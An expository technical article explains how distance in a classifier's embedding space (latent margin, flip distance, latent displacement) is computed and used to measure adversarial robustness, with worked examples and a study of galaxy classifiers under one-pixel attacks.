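# Latent-space distance as a measure of classifier robustness, and the limits of comparing it across networks

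## Classifiers, embeddings and robustness

A neural classifier is a function, fitted to labelled examples, that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It is robust to the extent that small changes to the input do not change the label. Robustness is usually measured by how much the input can change before the label switches. A classifier also converts each input into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, before assigning a label, and some studies instead measure robustness by how far this vector moves before the label switches.

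An example is a small network that classifies photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, including cat, dog and ship. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so the input $x$ is a list of 3,072 numbers, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. The network's embedding has 64 numbers.

### Feature extractor and head

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, split a classifier of this kind into two parts. The feature extractor, written $h$, is everything up to and including the penultimate layer. It maps the photograph $x$ to its embedding $z = h(x)$, a point in a 64-dimensional latent space. The head is the final linear layer. It holds one weight vector $w_k$ and one bias $b_k$ for each class $k$, and it computes one score per class, the logit:

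$$f_k(x) = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$$

The label is the class with the largest logit. If "cat" gets 5.1, "dog" gets 4.6 and every other class gets less, the label is "cat".

The head in this example has 650 parameters (ten weight vectors of length 64, plus ten biases) and computes only weighted sums, so all the nonlinear computation happens in $h$.

### Where the label changes

A decision boundary is the set of points where two classes tie for the largest logit, and crossing it changes the predicted label. The boundary looks very different in latent space than in input space.

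In latent space, "cat" and "dog" tie where

$$(w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{dog}}) \cdot z + (b_{\text{cat}} - b_{\text{dog}}) = 0.$$

This is a linear equation in $z$, so its solutions form a hyperplane, the many-dimensional version of a plane. Each pair of classes has one. The region of latent space labeled "cat" is therefore bounded by at most nine hyperplanes, one for each other class, and the head's weights determine exactly where they lie.

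In input space, the same tie occurs at every photograph $x$ where $(w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{dog}}) \cdot h(x) + (b_{\text{cat}} - b_{\text{dog}}) = 0$. Because $h$ is not linear, a flat boundary in latent space can correspond to a surface of almost any shape in input space.

The many networks built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, are a technical exception. Within a patch of input space where the same units stay on, the whole network is linear, so the boundary is flat. But Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that a network with $n$ such units can split into as many as $2^n$ linear cases. Its input-space boundary therefore consists of very many small flat facets that meet at angles. Latent space is simpler because it has only one plane per pair of classes.

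A classifier's decision boundary can look smooth close up. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, plotted two-dimensional slices of the input-space boundary near randomly chosen images for three classifiers. The boundary curved very little in these slices, except at junctions where the boundaries of different classes meet.

### What counts as a small change

A perturbation $\delta$ is a change added to the input $x$ to get the altered input $x + \delta$. Its size depends on the norm used to measure it. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value of any entry.

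Two changes to an image can have nearly the same L2 norm but very different L-infinity norms. Turning one white pixel black gives an L-infinity norm of 1, the largest possible, and an L2 norm of $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255, which is barely visible, gives an L-infinity norm of about 0.03 and an L2 norm of 1.74.

An adversarial example is a real input altered by a small, deliberately constructed perturbation that makes a classifier label it wrongly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found hardly perceptible perturbations by maximising the network's prediction error, and the same perturbation often caused a second network trained on different data to misclassify the input. Defences developed since then have not eliminated the problem, and a 2026 theoretical paper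 is titled *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*.

The input margin turns this into a number for each image. It is the size, in a stated norm, of the smallest perturbation that changes the label:

$$d_{\text{in}}(x) = \inf\{\|\delta\| : \text{label}(x+\delta) \neq \text{label}(x)\}$$

The literature has several names for it. *DeepFool* (2015), which introduced a fast way to approximate it, calls it the robustness of the classifier at the point $x$.

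Robust accuracy measures the robustness of a whole classifier: it is the share of test images that get the correct label and keep it under every perturbation up to a chosen size $\varepsilon$. For CIFAR-10, a common choice is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. Robust accuracy can be much lower than ordinary accuracy. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list a network trained to be provably robust that labels 57.19% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. A verifier, a program that tries to prove that no allowed perturbation changes an image's label, could certify 35.49% at 8/255.

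Most studies estimate robust accuracy by running an attack, an algorithm that searches for an adversarial example, and counting the images on which it fails. A failed search doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists, so the estimate can be too high but not too low. The estimates are consistent with one another, though. Ngnawé and colleagues used one attack to estimate the input margin of every test image, then calculated the share of images that were correctly classified and had a margin above 8/255. They compared this share with the robust accuracy from AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks. Averaged over their CIFAR-10 models, the two figures differed by 1.3 percentage points.

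Adversarial training is one of the more successful ways to raise robust accuracy. Ordinary training picks weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss $L$ on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the loss under the worst allowed perturbation of each image. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, write the objective as

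$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

where $y$ is the correct label. In practice an attack supplies an approximate answer to the inner maximum at each training step. An early version by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave equal weight to clean and perturbed images of handwritten digits. The error rate on perturbed digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the trained network did still fail on one, it failed with high confidence, 81.4% on average.

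### Attacks and accidents

Attacks find perturbations by search. Cameras, compression software and failing hardware also perturb images, but nobody chooses those perturbations to do harm. A perturbation found by search can be far smaller than an accidental one with the same effect.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a single linear unit to explain why tiny changes to an input can have a large effect. Suppose the unit's weight vector has $n$ entries with average magnitude $m$. If every input value changes by $\varepsilon$, with the same sign as its weight, the unit's output rises by $\varepsilon m n$. With 3,072 inputs, changes too small to see add up to a large change in the output. If the signs of the input changes are random, their effects mostly cancel, and the expected change in the output is zero.

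Fawzi and colleagues found that, for an input with $d$ numbers and a boundary that does not bend much, noise in a random direction has to be roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as long, in L2, as the shortest perturbation that changes the label. This is because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost parallel to the boundary, with only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length pointing toward it. The factor is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and about 400 for the larger images of ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in a thousand classes.

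An image can withstand heavy random noise and still lie very close to the decision boundary. An attacker can find a much smaller perturbation that crosses the boundary by searching even a small part of the input space. If the search is limited to a random subspace with a hundredth of the input's dimensions, the theory predicts that the shortest successful perturbation is ten times as long as the unrestricted minimum. For LeNet, a small convolutional network, the measured average on CIFAR-10 was about eleven times.

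An average is the natural measure of robustness to accidental changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as expected accuracy over the corruptions that occur in the world, rather than worst-case accuracy under changes of small norm. Their benchmark applies fifteen kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, including the grainy noise of dim light, the stray bright and dark pixels that bit errors can leave, and JPEG compression artefacts. ResNet was much more accurate than AlexNet, but the increase in error rate from clean to corrupted images hardly changed between them.

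Scientific images routinely pick up defects from compression and blurring. In *Robustness of deep learning algorithms in astronomy*, Ćiprijanović, Perdue and colleagues (2021) warn that these can act as inadvertent attacks on a brittle network. No adversary chooses the defects in telescope images, so average-case robustness is arguably more relevant to astronomers than worst-case robustness. The input margin is still useful because no perturbation smaller than the margin can change the label, whatever its origin.

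### Why not just compute the input margin?

Nobody knows how to verify a network's robustness efficiently. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so the running time of every known algorithm explodes in the worst case. The networks in their experiments had 300 ReLU units each, which gives $2^{300}$ on-off patterns, a 91-digit number. Their algorithm can ignore most of these patterns in practice, but this isn't guaranteed. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) showed that the same hardness applies to deciding whether any perturbation within a given distance changes the label, which is the question at issue here.

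In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate the smallest label-changing perturbation to within a factor of $0.99 \ln n$, where $n$ is the number of neurons. Their result measures perturbations by the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries.

These are worst-case theorems, and their proofs can use contrived networks, so real networks could be easier. Marro and Lombardi give some idea of how much easier by running an exact solver on networks with roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, tiny by current standards. They used about 2,300 images each from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. This took about 45,000 core-hours, and the solver still failed to determine the optimum for 12% of the MNIST examples and 16% of the CIFAR-10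 ones. Where it succeeded, the best of a pool of fast attacks had overestimated the true margin by only 4% on MNIST and 2% on CIFAR-10. So attacks approximate the margin well on networks small enough to check, but for large networks no exact answer is available for comparison.

Verifiers have improved since, but the trade-off remains. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), they either approximate the bounds or need more computation to be complete. Ladner and colleagues report results for α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, on a yes-or-no check at one fixed $\varepsilon$, which is easier than finding the margin. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per check, it timed out on 4.99% of 60,000 checks across six networks. The highest unresolved share was 14.33%, for a CIFAR-10 network at $\varepsilon = 2/255$, so that network's robust accuracy could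 be anywhere between 60.28% and 74.61%.

### The appeal of the embedding

Measuring distance in latent space avoids this difficulty, because the calculation doesn't involve $h$ once $z$ is known. One pass through the network gives $z$, and the distance from $z$ to the nearest hyperplane, called the latent margin, has a short closed-form formula. One can also perturb the image, run the network again and measure how far the embedding moves, as Ćiprijanović, Kafkes and colleagues (2021) did with galaxy images in *DeepAdversaries*.

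Convenience is not the only attraction. Pixel distance is a poor guide to what a picture shows. Slide a photograph of a cat one pixel to the left and many of its 3,072 numbers change, yet it is plainly the same cat. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) traces the problem to the assumption that pixels are independent of one another, and reports that Euclidean distance between the internal features of trained networks predicts human judgements of similarity much better. *Seeing Eye to AI?* (2025) builds on that finding to compare charts and other visualisations. Perhaps, then, a long distance in the embedding corresponds to a large change in what the picture means. (These perceptual measures draw on several layers of a network, so the result does not transfer automatically to the penultimate layer alone.)

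Goodfellow and colleagues argued early on that adversarial examples make feature distance a flawed stand-in for perceptual distance, since two images that nobody can tell apart land in different classes. Engstrom and colleagues showed the reverse failure, in which images that look different have nearly the same embedding. They adjusted one image until its embedding nearly matched that of an unrelated second image. In a network with ordinary training, the result still looked like the first image. In an adversarially trained network, the first image usually had to change a great deal to get close to the second image's embedding, and it came to resemble the second. Whether embedding distance follows meaning seems to depend on how the network was trained.

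Two questions remain. The first is whether a classifier tolerates larger changes to the image if its embeddings have to move further before the label changes. The second is whether these distances can be compared across networks. If the embeddings have to move 3 units in one network and 6 in another, the second network may be more robust, or the two latent spaces may just have different scales.

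## How distance in the embedding is calculated

In papers, "latent distance" can refer to any of three quantities. All three are Euclidean lengths in the same space, but each needs its own procedure. A large value is a good sign for some of them and a bad sign for another.

Latent displacement is the simplest. It is the distance between the embeddings of an image $x$ and an altered version of it:

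$$\|h(x+\delta) - h(x)\|_2$$

*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) scores large general-purpose image encoders by latent displacement, which does not depend on the label. Its metric applies one kind of perturbation at every setting in a range, takes the largest distance between any two of the resulting embeddings, and halves it. The embeddings have length one, so they are at most 2 apart and the score falls between 0 and 1, with smaller scores indicating a more robust encoder.

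Flip distance is the latent displacement of an image that the network labels correctly before an attack and incorrectly after it. A large value is supposed to mean robustness. Ćiprijanović and colleagues reason that if a training method makes a model more robust, an image will have to move further before it enters the region of a wrong class. They also measured plain latent displacement for noisier versions of the same galaxy images, whether or not the noise changed the label. Averaging flipped and unflipped images together would mix distances that should be large in a robust model with distances that should be small.

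The latent margin, the distance from an embedding $z$ to the nearest boundary, needs no altered image at all.

### From logits to distance

Suppose the head labels $z$ as class $i$, and let $c$ be any other class. The gap between their logits is

$$g = (w_i - w_c)\cdot z + b_i - b_c,$$

which is positive because $i$ wins. The boundary between the two classes is where $g = 0$. Moving the embedding by a vector $\eta$ changes the gap by $(w_i - w_c)\cdot\eta$. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so a step of length $\|\eta\|$ lowers the gap by at most $\|w_i - w_c\|\,\|\eta\|$. Closing the whole gap therefore takes a step of length at least $g/\|w_i - w_c\|$, and a step straight along $-(w_i - w_c)$ needs no more than that. The distance to the boundary with class $c$ is

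$$d(z, c) = \frac{|(w_i - w_c)\cdot z + b_i - b_c|}{\|w_i - w_c\|}.$$

The latent margin is the smallest of these distances over all the other classes.

For example, a head with three classes, a three-number embedding and no biases could have weight vectors $w_1 = (1,0,0)$, $w_2 = (0,1,0)$ and $w_3 = (-1,-1,0)$. The embedding $z = (3,1,2)$ then has logits 3, 1 and −4, so its label is class 1. The logit gap to class 2 is 2 and the weight difference $(1,-1,0)$ has length $\sqrt{2}$, which gives a distance of 1.41. The gap to class 3 is 7 and the weight difference $(2,1,0)$ has length $\sqrt{5}$, which gives a distance of 3.13. The latent margin is the smaller of the two distances, 1.41.

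The nearest boundary doesn't always belong to the class with the second-largest logit. With the same head, the embedding $(5,-2,0)$ gets logits 5, −2 and −3. Class 2 is the runner-up, but its boundary is 4.95 away and class 3's is 3.58 away, because $w_1$ is farther from $w_3$ than from $w_2$. This couldn't happen if every pair of weight vectors were equally far apart. As Ngnawé and colleagues point out, the latent margin would then equal the logit margin divided by a constant, which is one reason for using the logit margin as a stand-in. They also give the formula for other norms. The L-infinity distance, for example, is the logit difference divided by the L1 norm of the weight difference.

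*DeepFool* derived the formula, before it was used on embeddings, for classifiers that are linear in the pixels. In such a classifier, the region of each label is a convex polyhedron, and the shortest perturbation that changes the label crosses the nearest face. For a deep network, the DeepFool algorithm applies the formula to a linear approximation, moves the image, and repeats until the label changes. This procedure is not guaranteed to find the shortest perturbation. In latent space the head is already linear, so applying the formula once gives the exact distance.

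### Exact for the nearest class, a lower bound for the rest

Liu and Qin (2024), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, define the distance to class $c$ as the length of the shortest move that makes the head output $c$. The distance to the hyperplane where classes $c$ and $i$ have equal logits can be shorter, because a third class may have a higher logit than both at the nearest point on it. Liu and Qin prove that the hyperplane distance is never longer than the distance to the class, and that the two are equal for the class with the nearest hyperplane.

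The formula gives a lower bound on the distance from $z$ to $Z_c$, the set of embeddings that the head labels $c$. In this set, $c$ scores higher than every other class. Let $Z'_c$ be the set where $c$ scores higher than $i$, regardless of the other classes' scores. Every point of $Z_c$ is also in $Z'_c$, so $Z_c$ can't be closer to $z$ than $Z'_c$ is. The distance to $Z'_c$ is the distance to the hyperplane, which the formula gives.

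Let $c^*$ be the class whose hyperplane is nearest to $z$, and let $p$ be the point on that hyperplane closest to $z$. Every other class's hyperplane is at least as far from $z$ as $p$ is, so the straight path from $z$ to $p$ doesn't cross any of them. At $p$, each of those classes therefore still has a logit no larger than that of $i$. Since $i$ and $c^*$ tie at $p$, no class has a larger logit than $c^*$ there. So $p$ is on the edge of $Z_{c^*}$, and the distance from $z$ to class $c^*$ is exactly $\|p - z\|$.

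For the other classes, the bound can be smaller than the true distance. With the three-class head, the embedding $(3,2,2)$ belongs to class 1, and the formula gives a distance of 3.58 to class 3. This is the distance to $(-0.2, 0.4, 2)$, where classes 1 and 3 tie at −0.2 but class 2 wins with a logit of 0.4. The shortest route to class 3 ends at $(0,0,2)$, where all three classes tie, and its length is 3.61.

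With a linear head, each class's region is an intersection of half-spaces, so it must be convex. Liu and Qin are therefore wrong in this case to say that the exact distance has no closed form because the region is generally non-convex. The difficulty is that the nearest point of the region can lie on an edge or corner where several hyperplanes meet, as it does here. A standard convex solver could find that point. This difficulty doesn't affect the latent margin, which depends only on the nearest class.

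To find out how loose the bound is in practice, Liu and Qin compared it with an iterative search on a CIFAR-10 classifier. They adapted the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which normally looks for a small change to an image, to search the embedding instead. Any point the search finds is at least as far away as the true nearest point, and the formula never overestimates the distance, so the true distance lies between the two results. These differed by less than 1.5%. The formula is exact for the nearest class, so any difference there must have come from the search.

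The formula adds almost no computing time because the numerator is a difference between logits the network has already computed, and the denominators depend only on the head, so they can be computed once and stored. Classifying an image took 0.53 milliseconds on average, with or without the distance calculation. The search took 992.2 milliseconds per image per class, so covering the nine other classes of CIFAR-10 would take almost nine seconds per image. Liu and Qin wanted the distances in order to detect inputs unlike the training data. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) found that Liu and Qin's detector becomes more competitive on convolutional networks as the inputs get less familiar.

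### Why flip distance is longer

Flip distance is never less than the latent margin. If a perturbed image has a new label, its embedding $z'$ lies in the region of another class. The latent margin is the distance from $z$ to the closest such region, so the flip distance $\|z' - z\|$ must be at least as large. This is true for every image and attack, as long as both distances are measured in the same layer of the same network. A reported flip distance shorter than the latent margin would indicate a bug.

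The two can differ widely. Suppose an attack on an image with embedding $z = (3,1,2)$ produces a perturbed image with embedding $z' = (1.5, 2.5, 6)$.

| Point | Embedding | Logits | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, $z$ | (3, 1, 2) | 3, 1, −4 | 1 |
| Nearest boundary point, $p$ | (2, 2, 2) | 2, 2, −4 | tie between 1 and 2 |
| Perturbed, $z'$ | (1.5, 2.5, 6) | 1.5, 2.5, −4 | 2 |

The embedding has moved by $(-1.5, 1.5, 4)$, so the flip distance is $\sqrt{20.5} \approx 4.53$, more than three times the latent margin of 1.41. Most of the movement is along the third coordinate. Every class gives that coordinate a weight of zero, so moving 4.0 along it changes no logit. The rest of the movement has length 2.12 and heads directly for class 2. The first 1.41 of it reaches the boundary and the remaining 0.71 goes past. (The two parts are at right angles, so it is their squares that add up: $4.0^2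 + 2.12^2 \approx 4.53^2$.)

### Movement the head ignores

Moving an embedding in most latent-space directions does not change the outputs of a head with few classes. *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) works out the general case for a linear layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs. The input changes that leave every output unchanged form the null space of the layer's weight matrix. If the rows of the matrix are linearly independent, as they usually are after training, the null space has dimension $n - m$. For the CIFAR-10 network with a 64-number embedding and ten classes, the null space has 54 dimensions.

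The label depends on one dimension fewer than the logits do, because raising every logit by the same amount doesn't change which is largest. Only the differences between weight vectors matter, and with $K$ classes these span at most $K - 1$ dimensions, or nine for CIFAR-10's ten classes. The galaxy classifiers of Ćiprijanović and colleagues have 256-dimensional embeddings and three classes, so at most two of the 256 dimensions can affect the label.

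Language models have the same property. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) studies models that choose among four answers. Their final representation can move in 2,047 to 4,095 dimensions, depending on the model, but at most four of those dimensions affect the answers' scores. A change in the context can therefore move the representation a long way while hardly affecting the choice.

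If an embedding moved 20 units in a random direction in a 256-dimensional space, the expected share of the squared length in any two given dimensions would be 2/256. Only about 1.8 of the 20 units could then affect the output of a head that reads two dimensions. Actual displacements aren't random, because training separates the classes along the directions that the head reads. The share that affects the output is therefore probably larger, but it can't be calculated from the flip distance alone.

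Projecting $z' - z$ onto the space spanned by the weight differences $w_k - w_i$ gives the part of the movement that changes the differences between the head's logits. The length of the projection measures this part, and the remainder leaves those differences unchanged. Even the projection can include movement parallel to the boundary between two classes. In the example, adding the same amount to the first two coordinates changes all three logits but brings the embedding no closer to the boundary between classes 1 and 2.

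### Embeddings that no image produces

The latent margin assumes that every point in latent space is reachable, but an attacker can reach only the embeddings of actual images. Many penultimate layers end in ReLU units, whose outputs are never negative. If the three-class example had such a layer, class 3's logit, $-(z_1 + z_2)$, would be at most zero and the other two logits would be at least zero, so class 3 could never score higher than the other two. The formula would still give a distance of 3.13 from $z$ to class 3's boundary. Less extreme cases are harder to detect because the feature extractor's possible outputs have no simple description.

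Flip distances can also exceed the latent margin because no image, or no image near the original, may map to the nearest boundary point. Even an ideal attack then has to move the embedding farther to change the predicted class.

Turning a latent point back into an image requires an extra step. *LADDER* (2022), a training method that deliberately pushes embeddings across the boundary, trains a second network, a generator, to turn embeddings into images that show what the change looks like. In one example, pushing the embedding of a handwritten 3 across the boundary produces an image that the classifier labels 5. This proves that the generated image has the new label, but not that it has the embedding given to the generator. Running the image back through the feature extractor would check that.

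The same caution applies to plots of latent space. Ćiprijanović and colleagues draw "church window" plots, which colour a flat slice of latent space by predicted class. They take the embedding of the original galaxy image, add multiples of two displacement vectors (one from a one-pixel attack, one from noise) and run only the last layers of the network on each sum. Three points in each plot are embeddings of actual images (the original, the attacked version and the noisy version). The other points are calculated by adding vectors and may not correspond to any image.

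### How far past the boundary the attack goes

Common attacks search over images, and none of those discussed here minimises the distance travelled in latent space. The flip distance therefore depends on what the attack optimises instead. *AttackBench* (2024) sorts gradient-based attacks into two families. Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest input perturbation that changes the label. Fixed-budget attacks look for the perturbation, within a size limit $\varepsilon$, that maximises the classifier's error. These two goals conflict because a more confident misclassification usually takes a larger perturbation.

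In the worked example, suppose that the embedding moves in a straight line from $z$ to $z'$ as the perturbation grows. It then crosses the boundary two-thirds of the way along. The flip distance is 3.02 if the attack stops at the boundary, 4.53 if it stops at $z'$, and 9.06 if it continues past $z'$ for the same distance again, although the network, the image and the latent margin are the same in all three cases. Stopping at the boundary removes the overshoot, but 3.02 is still more than double the latent margin of 1.41, because the embedding has also moved 2.67 in the ignored direction by that point.

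The measured size of a perturbation in input space can depend heavily on the attack used. DeepFool stops almost as soon as the label changes, and multiplies the perturbation by 1.02 to make sure that the image crosses the decision boundary. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of a preset size that increases the network's error. For one CIFAR-10 network, *DeepFool* reports average perturbations of 2.3% of the image's Euclidean norm with the DeepFool algorithm and 12% with FGSM. For GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, it reports 0.19% and 4.7%.

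Attacks with the same aim can also give different distances. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) ran two attacks that search for small L2 perturbations on one adversarially trained MNIST network. The median perturbation size was 1.15 with the paper's new attack and 3.24 with the CW attack. Even the smaller figure is only an upper bound on the true minimum, as *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) notes for minimum-norm attacks in general.

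The best evidence that overshoot is a property of the attack rather than the network comes from *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026). Armenta ran six attacks on six ImageNet classifiers, aiming for 200 pairs of original and attacked images for each combination. For each pair, Armenta measured how far the logits moved and how much the "knowledge matrix" changed. This matrix is a table that splits each logit into contributions from every pixel value and from the biases. The ratio of the change in the matrix to the change in the logits is high when an attack hardly moves the logits.

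Ranking the attacks by this ratio gave nearly the same order in all six networks (Kendall's $W = 0.921$, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings). DeepFool, CW and the gradient-free Square attack had the highest ratios, followed by FGSM and then the multi-step attacks PGD and APGD. Armenta attributes this order to how far each attack pushes past the boundary. DeepFool, CW and Square stop when the label flips, while PGD and APGD use their whole budget and drive the logits far beyond that point. Ranking the attacks by logit movement alone gave even closer agreement across networks ($W = 0.975$).

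The details are less settled than the broad grouping. When Armenta repeated the analysis on three of the networks with a larger set of images, agreement on logit movement alone was lower, at 0.82, while agreement on the ratio was 0.97. For ResNet-152, DeepFool, Square, CW and FGSM could not be told apart from the data.

Armenta's ranking doesn't use embedding distance, but logit movement does put a floor under it. The change in the logits is the head's weight matrix applied to the change in the embedding. If $s$ is the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch a vector, then

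$$\|z' - z\| \ge \frac{\|\text{change in logits}\|}{s}.$$

An attack that pushes a network's logits far past the boundary must also move the embedding far. But an attack can also move the embedding far while barely changing the logits, if it moves the embedding in directions that the head ignores. An attack that stops at the boundary tends to give a shorter flip distance, though it may not for a particular image.

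The one-pixel attack of Ćiprijanović and colleagues picks its pixel by trial and error, keeping the candidates that most increase the score of the wrong class. It therefore favours pixels that push the image further across the boundary, and some of the flip distance may be overshoot. Using the same attack on two networks doesn't remove the problem, because the attack may overshoot more in one than in the other.

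### Images that never flip

An image that resists the attack has no flip distance, so many studies drop it. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) introduced the attack that Ngnawé and colleagues use to estimate input margins. The paper averages perturbation size over only the correctly classified images on which an attack succeeded, and it gives no such average for PGD because PGD doesn't try to minimise the distance. Ćiprijanović and colleagues attacked 150 galaxy images and kept those that flipped under both of the training methods they were comparing, which left 136 images for one network architecture and 134 for the other.

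Leaving out failed attacks removes the images on which a network is most robust, and a more robust network loses more of them. Suppose ten images all flip at a distance of 2 in network A. In network B, four of them flip at a distance of 2 and six never flip. The average over successful attacks is 2 for both networks, although B is harder to attack. Restricting the comparison to images that flip in both networks makes the samples match, but it still excludes the six images on which A and B differ.

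*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) has a better rule for perturbation sizes, which works equally well for flip distances. The rule assigns a distance of 0 to an image that the network already gets wrong and infinity to a failed attack, then takes the median. For perturbation sizes, the median is the size at which the network's accuracy falls to 50%. A mean would be useless because a single failed attack would make it infinite. *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) points out that the median also becomes infinite once attacks fail on more than half of the images. This would happen for network B. In such cases, the success rate has to be reported separately.

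Even among successful attacks, a few very long displacements can pull the mean above the median. Ćiprijanović and colleagues report both, and the mean is 5% to 20% larger in all eight of their comparisons, which cover noise as well as the one-pixel attack.

By contrast, Armenta's main tables include failed attacks and exclude only the pairs whose logits didn't change. On VGG, one of the six networks, 29% to 33% of the stored pairs in the three attacks examined were failures. Excluding them lowered the median ratio by 12% to 39% and swapped the top two attacks in that network's ranking.

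## A galaxy-classification study that used embedding distance

*DeepAdversaries*, the galaxy study by Ćiprijanović and colleagues, was an early explicit use of flip distance to measure robustness. It compared ordinary training with domain adaptation, which trains a network so that its embeddings of two datasets overlap. The two datasets in this study were low-noise and high-noise images. With domain adaptation, the average flip distance more than doubled in the larger of two networks, and the team concluded that the network had become more robust.

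The study addressed a practical worry about the Legacy Survey of Space and Time, a ten-year sky survey by the Vera C. Rubin Observatory. Astronomers want to train classifiers on simulations or older images and use them on the survey's images, which will have different noise and the occasional bad pixel.

### Simulated galaxies at two noise levels

The galaxies come from IllustrisTNG100, a simulation of the universe that includes gas, stars, dark matter and black holes. The team extracted images in three colour filters and used a formula based on two statistics to label the galaxies as spirals, ellipticals or mergers (merging galaxies). The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly the light is distributed over the pixels, and $M_{20}$ measures how spread out the brightest 20% of the light is. Straight lines on a plot of one statistic against the other separate the classes, so two nearly identical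 galaxies can have different labels if a line runs between them.

The dataset contained 14,312 spirals, 8,151 ellipticals and only 2,542 mergers. The team flipped and rotated the mergers to get 12,710 images, then split the dataset at random into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. Copies of the same merger could therefore end up in both the training and the test set, which would inflate the measured accuracy on mergers.

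Each galaxy has a low-noise image, which simulates ten years of observing, and a high-noise image, which simulates one year. Each year of observing includes 552 seconds of exposure in two of the filters and 240 in the third. Ten times the exposure increases the ratio of signal to random sky noise by a factor of about $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$. Both images include blur from the atmosphere and the telescope. The final images are 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness values from 0 to 1.

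### The one-pixel attack

Cosmic rays, dead camera pixels and compression errors can corrupt a few pixels and leave the rest of an image intact. To simulate such errors, the team used the one-pixel attack, which Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) introduced in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*. It changes a single pixel by any amount, whereas most attacks change every pixel slightly.

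The attack chooses which pixel to change by differential evolution, a search method that needs only the network's output probabilities. In the original version, a candidate is a list of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its three new colour values. The search starts with 400 random candidates. Each iteration creates 400 more, each by combining three randomly chosen members of the population. Each new candidate is compared with one old candidate and replaces it only if it does better, for instance by giving the wrong class a higher probability. Because a new candidate can replace only the one it is compared with, the population stays varied and the search is less likely to get stuck. Su and colleagues allowed up to 100 iterations, and Ćiprijanović and colleagues allowed up to 80.

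The attack is best known for fooling networks on about 68% of CIFAR-10 images. That figure comes from a modified test set with blurred, rotated and otherwise altered images, and it includes images that the networks already got wrong. On the standard test set, Su and colleagues' attack succeeded on 23% to 35% of correctly classified images, depending on the network. The galaxy classifiers were much easier to fool, and the attack changed their classification of about nine in ten images.

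Cosmic rays hit at random, so random one-pixel changes resemble them more closely than optimized ones do. Su and colleagues tried both on the modified CIFAR-10 images. Random search fooled one network on 50% of the images, and differential evolution fooled it on 69%. On another network, the figures were 16% and 64%. The random search made many attempts per image, so a single accidental error would succeed less often. The one-pixel attack also does not represent adversarial perturbations in general. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) points out that a network can be vulnerable to the usual attacks and resist this one, or the reverse.

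### Training with and without domain adaptation

The team trained two architectures, ConvNet and ResNet18. ConvNet has three convolutional layers and about 1.2 million parameters, 99% of them in the layer that computes the embedding. ResNet18 is a standard, deeper network with about 11.2 million parameters.

Ordinary training minimised the cross-entropy loss $L_{\text{CE}}$, which penalises low probability on the correct class, over the labelled low-noise images. Rarer classes got more weight per image. Domain adaptation added a second term:

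$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda L_{\text{MMD}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.05$$

The new term is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two clouds of points are. It relies on a similarity score for pairs of embeddings,

$$k(a,b) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|a-b\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 when the two coincide and close to 0 when they are several widths $\sigma$ apart. The team combined scores with several widths. If $z_i$ are the embeddings of $N$ low-noise images and $u_i$ those of $N$ high-noise images, then

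$$L_{\text{MMD}} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\left[k(z_i,z_j) + k(u_i,u_j) - k(z_i,u_j) - k(u_i,z_j)\right].$$

The first two terms measure similarity within each dataset, and the last two measure similarity between the datasets. When the clouds overlap completely, the terms cancel on average and the loss is about zero. The formula uses no labels, so the noisy images can be unlabelled.

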